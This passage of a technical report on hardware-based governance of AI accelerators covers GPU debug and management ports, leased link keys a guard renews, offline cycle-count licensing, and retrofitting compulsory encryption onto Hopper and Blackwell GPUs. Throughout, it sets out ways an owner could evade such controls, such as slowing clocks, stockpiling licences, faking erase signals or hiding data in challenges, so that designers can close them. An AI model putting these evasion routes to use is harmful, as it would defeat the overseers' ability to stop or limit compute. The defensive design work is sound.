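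(100 × 10⁹ bytes) ÷ (100 × 10³ bytes per second) = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Over the debug port, it takes:

(100 × 10⁹ bytes) ÷ (6.25 × 10⁶ bytes per second) = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

The encrypted PCIe connection that Asad and Grunseid measured moves about 10 GB per second, so it would need about 10 seconds.

Inference (running a finished model) requires loading the weights only once, because they stay in memory until the accelerator resets or loses power. Suppose each request has 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output, at 4 bytes per token. Each request is then 8 kilobytes, so even the management bus could carry about 12 requests per second. The owner could also load thousands of accelerators at once, because each has its own port. If each accelerator restarted once a month, it would spend 39% of its time loading weights over the management bus, but only 0.6% over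 the debug port.

A model that is too large for one accelerator would be much harder to run this way, because the accelerators would have to exchange data for every token. Training across many accelerators has a similar problem. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and each accelerator must send 10 GB of weight changes after every step. At 50 megabits per second, each exchange takes about 27 minutes, and communication takes about five years in total. However, some training methods exchange changes only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the total falls to 3.7 days, so a designer shouldn't assume that a slow port rules out training.

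These examples require a port that can write to workload memory and start a program. A port without that access can't carry a workload at any speed, but it may still be able to switch off the protection or reveal a key. Even a slow port is fast enough for either, because the mode may depend on a single bit and a 256-bit key takes about a third of a millisecond to cross the management bus.

A designer who can't remove memory access from a port could limit the port's speed in hardware. At 1 kilobyte per second, an operator could still read temperatures and error counts, but loading 100 GB would take about three years. A 50 MB firmware update would take 14 hours, so updates would have to use the encrypted host link.

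### What NVIDIA closes in confidential mode

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that JTAG access is disabled while a Hopper or Blackwell GPU is in confidential mode. They also say the GPU blocks every management path that could reach a customer's data and limits the remaining paths to anonymous information about the card's health.

Performance counters are off too, because an attacker might use them to infer what a program is doing. Asad and Grunseid ran into related restrictions on B200s. NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Systems, stopped tracing GPU programs, and a standard function for measuring elapsed time sometimes returned negative values. Asad and Grunseid measured time with another GPU register instead, so at least one clock is still available. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems.

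Profiling helps programmers make programs faster, so NVIDIA also offers a developer-tools mode that keeps the encryption on but makes the performance counters available again. For Hopper, NVIDIA lists profiling and GPU crash dumps among the supported developer tools, but not debuggers such as cuda-gdb, which let a programmer pause a program and inspect it. A crash dump records part of the GPU's state after a failure, so an assessor should check that it leaves out keys.

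The performance counters themselves pose little threat to a guard scheme. The owner already knows what their own programs do, so the main concern is whether the counters reveal anything about the security processors. The counters could also help the guard, which could receive them over an authenticated link and compare them with the workload the owner declared. A scheme might therefore keep the counters for the computing cores and remove those for the security processors.

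JTAG and management access matter more, and NVIDIA's assurances about them apply only to confidential mode. NVIDIA says that no confidential-computing features are active in the H100's ordinary mode, so an owner who switches to that mode may regain whatever access NVIDIA had blocked. The white paper doesn't say whether production GPUs accept JTAG commands in ordinary mode, or after power-on but before confidential mode takes effect. It also doesn't say whether hardware or firmware closes the port.

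The management restrictions protect a customer's data from the operator, but the operator can still change the GPU's configuration through the management controller. The designer of an encrypted-only accelerator would need to limit what the management controller can write as well as what it can read.

### Experiments on the H100's registers and data routes

The scan of the H100's control registers by Gu and colleagues compared one GPU in ordinary mode with another in confidential mode. The full results were:

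| Result of a read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

According to the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the firewall hides 99.78% of the control registers. The test does not fully support this claim, because a zero can also mean that no register exists at that address. The number of positions that return a non-zero value fell by 99.7%, which is a more informative measure.

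The scan covered only reads, so a register that returned zero might still accept writes. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them. An assessor would need the same information about every register that accepts writes.

Gu and colleagues used a different test for each of the six routes between the CPU and the GPU. The last column of the table is an inference about a system in which a guard holds the keys instead of the driver.

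| Route | Test | What remains exposed | Value to an owner evading a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | Decoded the commands and examined the shared memory from the host | Message headers and queue positions | Might reorder, repeat or omit approved commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timed 4,394 transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Large transfers take noticeably longer, which reveals their size | Very little |
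| Reports of memory faults | Ran a program that deliberately caused faults | A pointer that shows when new reports arrive | Very little |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Traced how the driver sets up its encrypted channels | Queue positions and completion signals used during setup | Might disrupt setup, but can't alter signed commands |
| Memory erasure | Traced the signed commands that erase memory | The commands are readable, and their completion signals have no protection | Might falsely report that memory is empty |
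| CUDA programs and their data | Recorded calls to the encryption library | Unknown, because the software is closed | Potentially large |

None of the weaknesses described lets an attacker forge an encrypted or signed command. Most of them leak data, which is almost no use to an owner who supplied that data. In today's system, that owner doesn't need the other weaknesses either, because their own driver holds the session keys.

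These interfaces become relevant once a guard or a protected part of the CPU holds the link keys. Suppose the guard orders the accelerator to erase one job's memory and then load another job. If the owner could suppress the erase command or fake its completion signal, the new job might be able to read the old job's data. Authenticated replies would prevent the owner from faking the signal. The guard should also number its commands and have the accelerator reject any gap or repetition.

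The CUDA route matters most because it carries the programs that the GPU runs. Gu and colleagues identified its keys but could only speculate about how it protects the instructions that launch a program. A guard can't control workloads reliably if nobody outside NVIDIA can check that route.

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information and either making transfer times constant or adding random variation to them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper records no reply. Newer versions of NVIDIA's driver have separate keys for memory erasure, one of which was still unused when the researchers looked. They speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use that key to encrypt the erasure commands.

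The experiments covered one type of server, with a single H100 assigned to each virtual machine. They did not test JTAG, the management buses or NVIDIA's repair modes. They don't show that those interfaces are closed, or that a Blackwell GPU exposes the same registers.

### Repair access and its costs

The factory can permanently disconnect internal debug access by burning a fuse before the chip ships. The owner can't reverse this with software or a stolen signing key. Boundary scan can stay open for the board factory, as long as it can't reach internal memory or hold the chip in an unprotected state. But the manufacturer won't have internal debug access either if the chip later fails.

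If 1% of an owner's 10,000 accelerators need internal diagnosis each year and each accelerator costs $30,000, replacing all 100 instead of diagnosing them would cost $3 million a year, or 1% of the cluster's purchase price. The manufacturer might also miss a design fault that will damage other accelerators. Built-in self-tests and error logs can replace some debug access, but engineers have to anticipate which information they will need.

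**Authenticated debug.** Instead of closing the port permanently, the manufacturer can make it open only after a cryptographic check:

1. A technician connects to the chip, which returns its identity and a fresh random number.
2. An authority reviews the request and signs the identity, the random number, the permitted level of access and a time limit.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key fingerprint in its fuses.
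4. The chip opens only the permitted functions and closes them when the time expires or the chip resets.

The signed identity keeps the owner from using the authorization on another chip. In the example above, the authority would review about two requests a week. But a stolen signing key could open every accelerator, and a flaw in the code that checks the signature might do the same. Several parties could share the key, as they could for the root key that certifies guards.

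Authorizing a legitimate request is also risky if the accelerator stays with its owner. At 50 megabits per second, the owner could load 22.5 GB in a one-hour session, which is enough for a small model. The chip should therefore reset and erase its memory at the end of each session so that the model can't keep running. For deeper access, the owner could send the accelerator to a repair facility that the overseers supervise. If shipping delayed each of the 100 accelerators by two weeks, the cluster would lose 1,400 accelerator-days a year, or 0.04% of its capacity.

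**Guard-approved unlocking.** The guard could approve routine diagnosis on site, without waiting for the authority, and record each session for an inspector. However, technicians may need the port because the guard or its link has failed, so the authority must be able to authorize access without the guard. An emulator with a stolen guard key could also open the port, which might help the owner extract secrets from the accelerator. The guard should therefore be able to unlock only error logs and fixed tests, and access to memory or processor control should require the authority's signature.

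The chip can delete session keys and clear its memory before it opens the debug port, which protects a customer's data from the repair technician. The chip can't erase an identity secret stored in fuses, so the hardware must also block the debug port from reading that secret. Erasure makes diagnosis harder because it removes what was in memory when the fault occurred. The chip could first save a short error record that contains no workload data or keys.

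Erasure also does not stop an owner from loading a new workload through the open port, since the owner has a copy of the model and can reload it. An encrypted-only accelerator must therefore keep enforcing its link rules during debugging and disable its computing cores except to run fixed tests. Some faults appear only under a real workload, and engineers would have to reproduce those at a supervised facility.

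## Using expiring link keys to renew permission to operate

Secure systems regularly replace their session keys, because every message encrypted with the same key gives an attacker slightly more data to analyze. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the documentation for its GPU management software, expresses the threshold for replacing a key as "attacker advantage", which in cryptography means how much better than guessing an attacker could do. This threshold protects the user's data and is unrelated to whether the user has permission to run the GPU.

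A guard could use the same procedure to enforce rules, issuing each link session key for a fixed period and withholding the next one if the owner broke a rule. The key would then act as a lease, a permission to operate that lapses unless the guard renews it. Unlike blocking an order to stop, blocking a renewal would not let the owner keep operating, because the lease would still run out.

### One renewal cycle

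The following cycle combines two published ideas. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose for forming a cluster, the approval for a connection can include a time limit. In the off-switch that Petrie designed, each permission answers a fresh random number. Suppose a key-broker guard has issued 24-hour keys for the link between accelerator 1234 and its CPU:

1. **Request.** After 12 hours, the accelerator generates a random number and sends it to the guard with a signed report on its firmware.
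2. **Check.** The guard verifies the signature and confirms that the owner still meets the conditions for renewal.
3. **Fresh key.** The guard generates new session keys and encrypts them separately for the accelerator and the protected part of the CPU. It also signs a message to the accelerator that contains the random number and the length of the lease.
4. **Switchover.** Both ends load the new keys into a spare key set and change over without losing data, as PCIe encryption already allows.
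5. **Erasure.** The accelerator erases the old keys and starts to count down the new lease.

If the check fails, the guard sends nothing, and the old keys work for another 12 hours. The standard message for programming PCIe keys has no field for an expiry time, so the third step needs a new message and new accelerator firmware. The hardware must also support changing keys during a session. NVIDIA's early confidential-computing software for Hopper could not do this, so a daily lease would have required restarting the virtual machine every day.

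Renewal can depend on more than the owner's licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each renewal specify a minimum version of the guard's rules, so that an owner can't avoid new rules by refusing to install them. Renewal could also require that auditors have received evidence about recent workloads.

The guard also needs permission from an authority, perhaps renewed less often than the link keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, separates a slow online process that signs licences from a fast offline one that measures use and enforces the limit. Similarly, an authority might license a guard for 30 days while the guard renews link keys daily. The accelerator would stop within a day if the guard detected a violation, but it could run for up to 30 days after the authority decided to withdraw permission. The guard should shorten its last link lease to end when the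 guard's licence does.

### Who enforces expiry

If only the guard tracks when a lease expires, the key can remain usable afterward. Suppose a key-broker guard deletes its copy of a peer-link key after 24 hours, but accelerators 1234 and 1235 keep theirs. They can continue to exchange data indefinitely because the guard does not carry their traffic. A link closes if either end erases its key. On the host link, the owner may control the other end, so the accelerator has to erase the key itself. An in-line guard can end a lease on its own link by refusing to pass any more traffic.

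An accelerator could decide when to erase a key by using a clock, a usage counter or a fresh challenge:

| Method | Power loss | Clock tampering | Replay of an old lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time clock and expiry date | The clock needs a battery, or it loses the date | The owner may slow the clock or set it back | Fails as long as the clock is right |
| Usage counter | The count disappears unless the chip saves it in protected memory | Slowing the chip also slows its work | Works unless the chip permanently records which leases it has used |
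| Fresh challenge | The chip forgets its random number and requests a new lease | The challenge is unaffected, but the chip needs a timer to know when the next one is due | Fails because the old lease contains the wrong number |

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* asked for a real-time clock with its own protection against tampering, and for a power source that the owner can't cut. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, instead counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can track. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed 1.8 GHz, it would last:

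10¹⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 556,000 seconds ≈ 6.4 days

An owner who halves the chip's speed makes the licence last twice as long but gets no more work from it. But the owner can leave the chip idle and save the allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

A counter works well with a challenge, which is a random number the accelerator sends when it requests a lease. The accelerator powers on with no keys and no allowance. Once it has a lease, it counts down the cycles and erases the keys at zero. Because a power cut ends the lease, the chip needs neither a battery nor a permanent record. Each renewal should replace the remaining allowance instead of adding to it, or the owner could collect many leases in advance. The counter should also use the clock that drives the computing cores. If it had a separate clock, an owner who slowed that clock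 tenfold could turn a 24-hour lease into a 10-day one. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks on the chip to detect such tampering.

A lease could also expire after a set amount of traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 already counts the data it sends over NVLink and PCIe, and that added logic could enforce a limit set in a licence. But a traffic limit affects workloads very unequally. A 1-petabyte lease would last 37 minutes on an H100 sending data over NVLink at its full 450 gigabytes per second, but would cover 125 billion inference requests of 8 kilobytes each.

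### What stops at expiry

Once the accelerator has erased its keys, it can't receive new data or commands, and it can't take part in collective operations such as an all-reduce. A large training run therefore stops at the next exchange, usually within seconds.

A program already on the chip may keep running after the lease ends. An owner who expected to be refused renewal could load a small model, 100 GB of training text and a program that runs for weeks. The accelerator couldn't send out the result without a key, but the owner could collect it if the lease was later renewed. To prevent this, the accelerator should halt its computing cores when the lease ends. This leaves the memory intact, so an owner whose lease lapsed by accident can resume after renewal.

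**Immediate cut-off** limits operation most tightly but can waste work. If a training run on 100,000 accelerators saves its progress every hour and stops at a random moment, it loses 50,000 accelerator-hours of work on average.

**A grace period** avoids this loss, but allowing a full day of normal operation would double a 24-hour lease. The accelerator could instead halt its cores and keep its keys for a few minutes to send out data. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured over encrypted PCIe, saving 100 GB takes about 10 seconds if the storage system can keep up. Requesting renewal early may make even this short grace period unnecessary, because an owner whose request fails after 12 hours has another 12 hours to save the work.

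**Reduced performance** is already in commercial use. NVIDIA's vGPU software divides a GPU among several virtual machines, which lease their licences from a server. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine without a licence starts at full capability but slows down over time, with CUDA programs degraded after 20 minutes and stopped after 24 hours. Both periods start when the virtual machine boots, so if a guard used the same rule, an owner could evade it by restarting every 20 minutes.

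Reducing link bandwidth would slow training much more than inference, which needs very little. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the chip's internal memory system instead. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100 running two calculations typical of language models, cutting the capacity of the shared cache to one-eighth reduced prompt-processing speed by up to 80% but hardly affected output generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed output generation instead. A chip would probably need both restrictions to slow inference reliably.

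An accelerator slowed by 80% can still do six days' worth of full-speed work every 30 days. Reduced performance therefore suits a short lapse, but it would not stop an owner who is willing to wait or has many accelerators.

### Choosing the lease period

A 24-hour lease limits use to about a day after the decision to refuse renewal, plus any work that continues on the chip. If 100,000 accelerators each renew once a day, the guards or the service behind them must handle:

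100,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 renewals per second

The table compares three periods, on the assumption that each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and that renewals are spread evenly over time.

| | 1 hour | 24 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals per second, if each accelerator waits until expiry | 28 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Renewals per second, if each renews halfway through | 56 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
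| Operations that 100,000 accelerators can perform after a refusal | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Longest outage that stops nobody, with renewal halfway through | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 15 days |

With a 30-day lease, an owner could complete a very large training run after being refused renewal. O'Gara and colleagues note that a former US executive order required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A one-hour lease permits only 1/720 as much computation after a refusal, but a brief network failure could stop compliant users.

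Renewing early matters more than the number of renewals. If accelerators with 24-hour leases waited until expiry to renew, a six-hour outage would stop a quarter of them. A training run that needed all 100,000 accelerators would fail within about a second, when the first lease ran out. Renewing halfway through each lease would prevent both problems and would add one renewal per accelerator each day.

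The service also needs spare capacity for restarts, because a power cut ends every lease at once. At 1.2 renewals per second, restarting 100,000 accelerators would take about a day. Restarting them in 10 minutes would require 167 renewals per second, a modest load for a few servers.

Long leases also complicate limits on cluster size. If an accelerator breaks and can't confirm that it has erased its keys, the guard can't safely give its place to another until the lease ends. vGPU software has a similar problem: when somebody abruptly powers off a virtual machine, NVIDIA's server can keep the machine's licence reserved for seven days. Suppose five accelerators a day fail this way in a cluster licensed for 16,000. If each accelerator renews halfway through its lease, a failed one has three-quarters of a lease left on average. About 113 places would then be unavailable at any time with 30-day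 leases, compared with about four with 24-hour leases.

Keys that last 24 hours and are renewed after 12 seem a reasonable starting point for a connected data centre. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication. A site without a network connection may need keys that last longer, and overseers would have to accept that it could keep computing for longer after they refuse renewal.

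### Petrie's firmware-based offline licensing

Offline licensing needs neither link keys nor a guard to limit an accelerator's use. In Petrie's version, a regulator signs a small file that identifies one accelerator and specifies a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The accelerator's firmware checks the signature and the identity, and confirms that the number is higher than any it has used. It then records the number, counts down the allowance and halts at zero until it receives another licence. Any unused allowance is lost when the accelerator powers off.

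When an offline license runs out, the whole chip halts, including work already in memory. The owner can't avoid this by rewiring the board, because the limit doesn't depend on the links. Unlike offline licensing, link leases can control which devices communicate. They also limit the damage when an owner has tampered with only some accelerators. A tampered accelerator that ignores its expiry can't use the old key with compliant peers, because they have erased their copies. Neither method works if the owner has tampered with every accelerator in the cluster.

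Petrie also warns that an owner might find a way to use the chip without triggering the check on its allowance, and he recommends tying that check to frequent operations. Link encryption is a good candidate because the port needs a key for every packet. He later proposed spreading the check across thousands of circuits on the die instead.

Recording licence numbers may be difficult on existing chips. Petrie suggests using spare fuses but thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits and a five-year life, the chip could accept one licence about every 18 days:

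5 × 365 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days

If the chip has no suitable memory, Petrie would have it send the regulator a request containing random data at each start-up. This would also make it harder to stockpile licences. With numbered licences, an owner could save 30 one-day licences and keep operating for a month after the regulator refused to issue more. To prevent this, Petrie would have the regulator require proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

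Offline licensing would be easier to introduce because it needs no new link protocol and chipmakers already license features. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers must buy a licence before using certain chip functions. An encrypted-only accelerator could combine the two approaches by using the same countdown to erase its link keys and halt its cores.

### Objections to leases

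Accidental shutdown is the most immediate worry. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues*, a troubleshooting page for its vGPU software, lists causes of licensing failures such as a clock that disagrees with the licence server, a firewall that blocks the connection and a server with no licences left. Leases obtained on the last day of an entitlement can also fail to renew. If one renewal in 100,000 failed and nobody noticed in time, 100,000 accelerators that renewed once per lease would have about 24 shutdowns a day with one-hour leases, one a day with 24-hour leases and one a month with 30-day leases.

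Renewing early leaves time to retry if an attempt fails. If the network stays down, Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the site on storage devices. He also recommends keeping backups of the issuer's signing keys in several places, because losing all of them would disable every accelerator permanently. These measures would prevent most accidents, but they wouldn't help if a software fault made the guards reject valid renewals.

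An issuer might also threaten to withhold renewals for reasons unrelated to safety. *Resourced Authority* calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". O'Gara and colleagues add that outsiders might attack such an issuer to disrupt legitimate work. Several parties could share the key, as they could share the root key that certifies guards. Requiring few signatures for a renewal would make it harder to coerce an operator by withholding renewals, but it would also let a few allies keep a violator running.

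Petrie and Aarne describe another safeguard, a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. This would weaken the threat but also leave a violator with some computing power. Nobody could repair a security flaw in that fallback without the owner's cooperation.

Military dependence is harder to resolve because armed forces are unlikely to rely on accelerators that a rival could stop during a war. Longer leases would only postpone the problem, since a war might outlast them. A state could control renewals for its own military accelerators, but the other parties would then need inspections or another way to confirm that it wasn't using them for prohibited training runs.

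Operators of secret sites also want to prevent data from leaving. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. But a fresh challenge, which is a random number, has to travel the other way, and malicious firmware could hide stolen data in it. If 100,000 accelerators each sent a 16-byte challenge once a day, they would send 1.6 MB a day in total. Leaking a 100 GB model at that rate would take about 171 years, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit into two challenges.

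For a secret site, the authority could instead number licences in advance and send them by courier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes licences that a chip verifies offline and the owner renews by physical delivery. NVIDIA already offers software licences for systems without a network connection, each tied to a particular machine. Nothing would need to leave the site, but each accelerator would need a permanent record of used licences, and its owner could stockpile unused ones before a conflict.

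## Adding an encrypted-only mode to accelerators already deployed

If manufacturers built an encrypted-only mode into new chips alone, today's accelerators would stay unrestricted for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Their estimate adds two periods:

- 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all leading designs, which is a rough guess.
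- 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful at the frontier, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI.

If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the changeover would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The earlier date looks optimistic, because Petrie and Aarne also cite reports that NVIDIA needs about three years for a major design change, which would bring the total time to 5.7 to 6.9 years. Slower sales growth would extend it further, because new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones.

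A retrofit could be much faster. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready by 2027 because companies plan to build huge data centres before 2030 and may still be using the same hardware afterwards.

### Five questions for each generation

In the table, "documented" means a manufacturer or a published test supports the answer, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the hardware works. Google's TPUs would need a separate assessment.

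| Question | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin | AMD MI350P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the silicon encrypt each link at a useful speed? | Host link yes, NVLink no (documented) | Yes, though the host link is slow (documented) | Yes, according to NVIDIA (documented); speed unknown | Some GPU communication (documented); which links and how fast unknown |
| Can signed firmware make encryption compulsory? | On the host link only (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Unknown |
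| Can the change be made irreversible? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the accelerator recognize an external guard? | Not today; firmware could probably add this (inferred) | Same as Hopper (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can anyone verify the installation? | Firmware version yes (documented); permanence unknown | Same as Hopper | Attestation available (documented); permanence unknown | Attestation available (documented); permanence unknown |

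### Enabling encryption and removing the alternative

NVIDIA has already added encryption features to accelerators after selling them. Driver r570 and firmware 1.7.0 let owners of Hopper GPUs use the mode that protects eight GPUs together. A user confirms in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that a later driver enabled NVLink encryption for B200s. Owners installed these updates because they wanted the features, and they could still run without encryption. Asad and Grunseid used an even newer driver and could still run their B200s in ordinary mode.

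An encrypted-only update would remove that option, along with any features that work only in ordinary mode. According to NVIDIA's release notes, these include sharing GPU data with graphics software and direct network access to GPU memory.

Today's confidential mode also requires a supported server CPU. For the eight-GPU Hopper mode, NVIDIA lists two generations of AMD's EPYC processors and two of Intel's Xeon. If an update forced GPUs into this mode, those in servers with unsupported CPUs would probably stop working. NVIDIA would therefore need to write firmware that enforces encryption without relying on a protected virtual machine, which is more work than removing the option to turn the mode off.

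### Speed of the encrypted links

The encrypted host link is slow but usable. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured transfers from the CPU to a B300 at 55 gigabytes per second in ordinary mode and 11 in confidential mode. The results for an H200, a Hopper GPU, were almost the same, at 55 and 10.

Transfers have to queue for a small number of secure channels, which limited speed more than the encryption arithmetic did. When Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's widest encryption instructions, speed fell by only 3.4%. Several processes running side by side reached 34 gigabytes per second on the B300.

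Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in one protected virtual machine with NVLink encryption on, but did not repeat the test with it off. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted, and no update can add encryption circuits to a finished chip. NVIDIA could disable NVLink instead, but the GPUs would then have to communicate through the CPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, roughly 45 times slower than the 450 that an H100 can send over NVLink. An encrypted-only Hopper GPU could still run models that fit on one chip, but it would be a poor choice for training large ones.

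For Rubin, the evidence on link encryption still comes from NVIDIA.

AMD advertises secure boot, attestation and encrypted GPU communication for its Instinct MI350P, but does not specify in its marketing text which links the encryption covers. On the host side, AMD has developed SEV-TIO, which lets a protected virtual machine check a device and then exchange data with it directly. A retrofit would need the GPU to support this too. AMD describes extending protection from the CPU to accelerators as a key challenge.

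### What encryption costs on Blackwell

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai published the most detailed public benchmark available. They ran each workload twice on the same server, which had eight B200s and Intel CPUs, and changed only the GPUs' confidential-mode bit and the type of virtual machine between runs.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | 1.5% lower throughput |
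| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% lower throughput |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, dense model, 16-bit numbers | 13% longer per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | 11% longer per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, dense model, 8-bit numbers | 24% longer per step |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token.)

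The slowdown has two main causes. Each command that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the CPU sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 2.28 milliseconds, which programmers can reduce by recording a long sequence of commands and submitting it as one unit. NVLink encryption also causes delay because it slows every exchange between GPUs. Software can't remove this second delay, but it can reduce the amount of data the GPUs exchange.

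The losses of 30% to 40% come from software poorly suited to confidential mode. Inference software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the software, so the GPU waits. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, and the loss fell to about 1% or less in most tests on one GPU.

The headline range of 1% to 3% for inference applies to fairly long outputs. With 256-token outputs, eight well-configured GPUs lost 14%. The headline figure for training, 10% to 13%, leaves out the 8-bit run. That run may be unrepresentative, because 8-bit training should be faster than 16-bit training, but here it was slower even in ordinary mode (14.5 seconds per step compared with 13.95).

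Yin and Wang of Phala Network independently compared ordinary and confidential modes on a B300. With default settings, a model with 27 billion parameters generated 4,522 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 3,550 in confidential mode, a loss of 21%. With the overlap between copying and calculation turned off, ordinary mode reached 4,153 and confidential mode 4,104, so they describe the remaining loss as about 1%. But an owner forced to use encryption would lose 9% compared with the original 4,522. Most of these figures come from single runs.

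NVIDIA tested another model on B300s and found losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9% across 14 configurations. All three groups work on confidential computing and so have some interest in reporting small losses, but they all found that encryption reduces inference performance only slightly if the software is adapted to it.

The results are much less informative about frontier training, because Asad and Grunseid tested one server with no external guard. In a cluster of thousands of accelerators, traffic between servers would also have to use the encrypted host link. That link carries 10 to 40 gigabytes per second, so it would be a bottleneck for a network card that can handle 100. A key-broker guard would add very little to this overhead, but an in-line guard would add its own delay to every transfer.

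Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, encrypted-only inference is affordable today. Encrypted-only training would need strong political backing, even before counting the cost of traffic between servers.

### Making encryption compulsory and permanent

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA could presumably sign a version that ignores the owner's mode setting and always encrypts, but nobody else could release one without its signature. Petrie and Aarne point out that other companies could update some of the components around an accelerator, which they make themselves, but that doesn't help here because the accelerator itself must refuse plaintext.

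Making the change permanent is harder. NVIDIA could use a spare fuse to mark a GPU as encrypted-only, but older firmware would not know to check that fuse. The GPU must therefore also reject older firmware. A permanent update could work as follows:

1. NVIDIA signs firmware that checks the fuse at start-up and offers no ordinary mode if somebody has burned it.
2. The owner or an inspector installs this firmware, which burns the fuse.
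3. The firmware raises the minimum version that the GPU will accept, so the owner can't reinstall an older one.
4. Every later version that NVIDIA signs for that model also checks the fuse.

With this arrangement, NVIDIA could keep selling GPUs with an ordinary mode and use the same firmware for them as for encrypted-only GPUs. The arrangement requires a spare fuse that firmware can burn and rollback protection that covers all the relevant firmware. NVIDIA's public documents do not make clear whether deployed GPUs have either. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing should resist, but do not explain how the GPU prevents it.

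A permanent change also makes mistakes harder to recover from. Version 1.6.0 of NVIDIA's Hopper firmware increased the risk that a GPU would disappear from the PCIe bus after a power cycle, and version 1.7.0 fixed this. If an encrypted-only update had a similar fault in its link encryption, the owner could not return to ordinary mode while waiting for a repair. NVIDIA should therefore test the update in reversible form first and burn the fuses only after the update has proved reliable.

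### Teaching an existing accelerator to recognize a guard

Today, the GPU negotiates its session keys with NVIDIA's driver on the CPU. To accept a guard instead, it needs to hold the fingerprint of the guard authority's root key, check the guard's certificate, and accept keys only from the guard.

The encrypted-only mode could probably be added entirely in firmware. The GPU's firmware already handles the SPDM handshake, and NVIDIA could include the root key's fingerprint in the signed image, where secure boot would protect it. This would use no extra fuses, but anyone with NVIDIA's signing key could replace the fingerprint. The GPU also needs to store its current pairing number. If it has too few spare fuses to do so, it could request a fresh pairing certificate at each start-up, as with a lease.

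The guard has to fit into existing servers. It could go in a PCIe drive slot. Petrie and Aarne note that each compute tray in an NVL72 rack has eight of these, some of which may be free. It could also replace the server's plug-in management module, which operators can swap without changing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne worry that an owner could falsify what such a module reads, because it isn't on the main data path. That risk matters less for a key broker, which only needs to exchange signed messages with the accelerator. An in-line guard would be much harder to add because it has to sit between the accelerator and its CPU.

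The links between accelerators are another obstacle. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, a program on the host, divides the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Activating or deactivating a group takes 10 to 20 seconds. A protected virtual machine can check that its GPUs are genuine, but it can't check which version of Fabric Manager configured the switches or where the switches will send its data.

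An owner who controls Fabric Manager could therefore turn four approved pairs of GPUs into one group of eight within seconds. To prevent this, the guard would need to control the NVLink keys.

### Verifying the update

Attestation can show which firmware a GPU is running. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the GPU's signed report with a list of approved versions, and an encrypted-only version could have its own entry on the list. The reports already distinguish some modes; for example, a GPU in developer-tools mode fails attestation.

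To check a whole cluster, an inspector could send every registered GPU a different random number and require all the answers within a few minutes. Each GPU has its own identity key, so one updated GPU can't answer for another. If the owner returned 9,990 valid answers for 10,000 GPUs, the inspector would ask to see the other ten.

An attestation check establishes only what the GPUs were running at the time. If the update is reversible, the owner can install it for the inspection and remove it the next day. The inspector would then have to repeat the check at unpredictable times or require each GPU to attest continuously. With a permanent update, one check could be enough, provided the attestation report includes the fuse's state and the minimum firmware version. It is unclear whether current reports include either.

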